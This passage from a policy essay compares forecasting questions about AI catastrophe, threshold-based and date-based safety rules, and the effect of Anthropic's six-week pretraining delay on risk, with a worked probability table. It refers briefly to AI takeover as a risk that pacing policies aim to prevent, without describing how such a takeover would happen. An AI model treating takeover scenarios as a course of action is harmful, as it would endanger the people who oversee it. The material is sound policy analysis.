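| Does machine intelligence reach parity with humans? | Platforms | 0.14% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than all ten from the platforms. Among questions that resolve in 2030, those from interviews were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

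This is good evidence that questions about concrete harms work better than popular ones. It is weaker evidence of how much better, because only eight people gave forecasts, many of which took a minute or less, and popular questions aren't written to predict extinction. A ninefold improvement on a very small amount can still be small, and even the best question left about 94% of the uncertainty.

The study also doesn't show that milestones are better than dates, because its questions combine them. For example, "Will AI deprive many people of their assets or votes *by 2030*?" names an event, which makes the answer relevant to the danger, and a year, which guarantees that there will be an answer.

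A question can also inform one person without reducing their disagreement with another. In the adversarial collaboration, the most informative question for the worried group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates by 2030. Learning the answer would not have changed the median sceptic's forecast, and on average it would have increased the disagreement between the middle pair by about 10%.

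### Thresholds and dates in policy

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly use milestones rather than dates. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level needs them during development too.

Such rules depend on someone noticing when a model reaches the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping people make weapons of mass destruction, though it had not established that the model had done so. This was the cautious choice, but it made the rule depend on what the developer could disprove instead of what the model could do. The opposite danger is that AI reaches a threshold years before anyone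 is ready, as it did with the virology test.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to relying on thresholds even if people can see them clearly. Under the policy he criticises, a company has to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and has to halt development if it can't. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Thieves could also steal the methods behind a dangerous model before the company builds or releases it. And because nobody knows in advance when the halt will come, other companies and governments may have too little time to agree on a response.

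Westover prefers restrictions that apply at once, such as banning companies from using any model made after January 2026 for AI research, or limiting the computing power spent on such research to 10% of its level at the end of 2026. An inspector can check a model's date more easily than how dangerous it is. However, the ban would be based on a model's date rather than what it can do, so it would cover a harmless new model and allow a dangerous old one.

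The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, combines risk thresholds with dates. Companies that sign it define tiers of risk based largely on capabilities. They also estimate when they reasonably expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. These estimates cover part of the distribution of dates on which the tiers could be reached, but not the probability of a catastrophe by any date, which would also require estimates of the risk at each tier.

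Even a company that plans only around thresholds needs these dates. Suppose better security takes 18 months to build, and the company will accept at most a 10% chance of being late. It has to start at least 18 months before the date by which it has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold. Colbourn's argument about the 10% date also applies here, though the stakes are lower.

Other policies combine dates and milestones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as moderating *when* developers build AI above a specified capability level. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period starts when a model that advances the frontier finishes training. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this period hopelessly short. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach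 a critical level. Six waits would add at most 84 days, and less if research continued on older models in the meantime.

### What a six-week delay changes

Anthropic's decision to postpone the main training run of its next model shows why it matters which probability a policy is meant to lower. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced the decision on 30 November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage stating that the run would move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and was not prompted by an incident.

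Lifland estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. That estimate concerns the arrival date and doesn't measure whether the delay would make AI any safer on arrival.

Suppose dangerous capabilities have a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, with half of that probability spread evenly over 2028. If they arrive, they carry a 20% risk of immediate catastrophe.

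| Change | Risk by the end of 2028 | Risk given the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 20% |
| Arrival 2.5 days later | 11.96% | 20% |
| Arrival one year later | 6% | 20% |
| Same arrival dates, better alignment and security | 11.4% | 19% |

Postponing the milestone by two and a half days lowers the dated risk for the end of 2028 by 0.04 percentage points. Lowering the risk given the milestone by one percentage point reduces the 2028 figure about fifteen times as much, and it also lowers the risk by 2100, which the postponement does not. The delay hardly mattered if the six weeks of work on alignment and security achieved nothing, but if that work achieved anything like a one-point reduction, the delay was worth far more than a postponement of two or three days would be on its own.

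The one-year row matches a stronger proposal by Larsen and Dean (2026). In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they estimate that a 15% cap on the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In the table, that delay halves the risk by the end of 2028 without making AI any safer. Larsen and Dean say a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

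Amodei's case for slowing down is about the risk given the milestone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on preventing harm to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and says that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland disagrees about the time required. He thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement, because the United States is not that far ahead of China.

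The September essay argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock doubt that the proposed waiting periods would add that much time. Extra days for the whole field would reduce the risk very little at any plausible rate of progress. Stephen McAleese guesses that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point, and at that rate two or three days would lower it by less than a hundredth of a point. The November delay is most likely to have reduced the risk if Anthropic used its six weeks to work on problems in the particular model it was about to train.

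The six-week delay could also have affected the risk through other companies. Westover argues that if a company slows down now, to its own disadvantage, a later agreement becomes easier because others can see that the company is serious. But Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay could let a less careful competitor reach dangerous capabilities first. The milestone would then arrive at almost the same time, and the risk given the milestone would rise.
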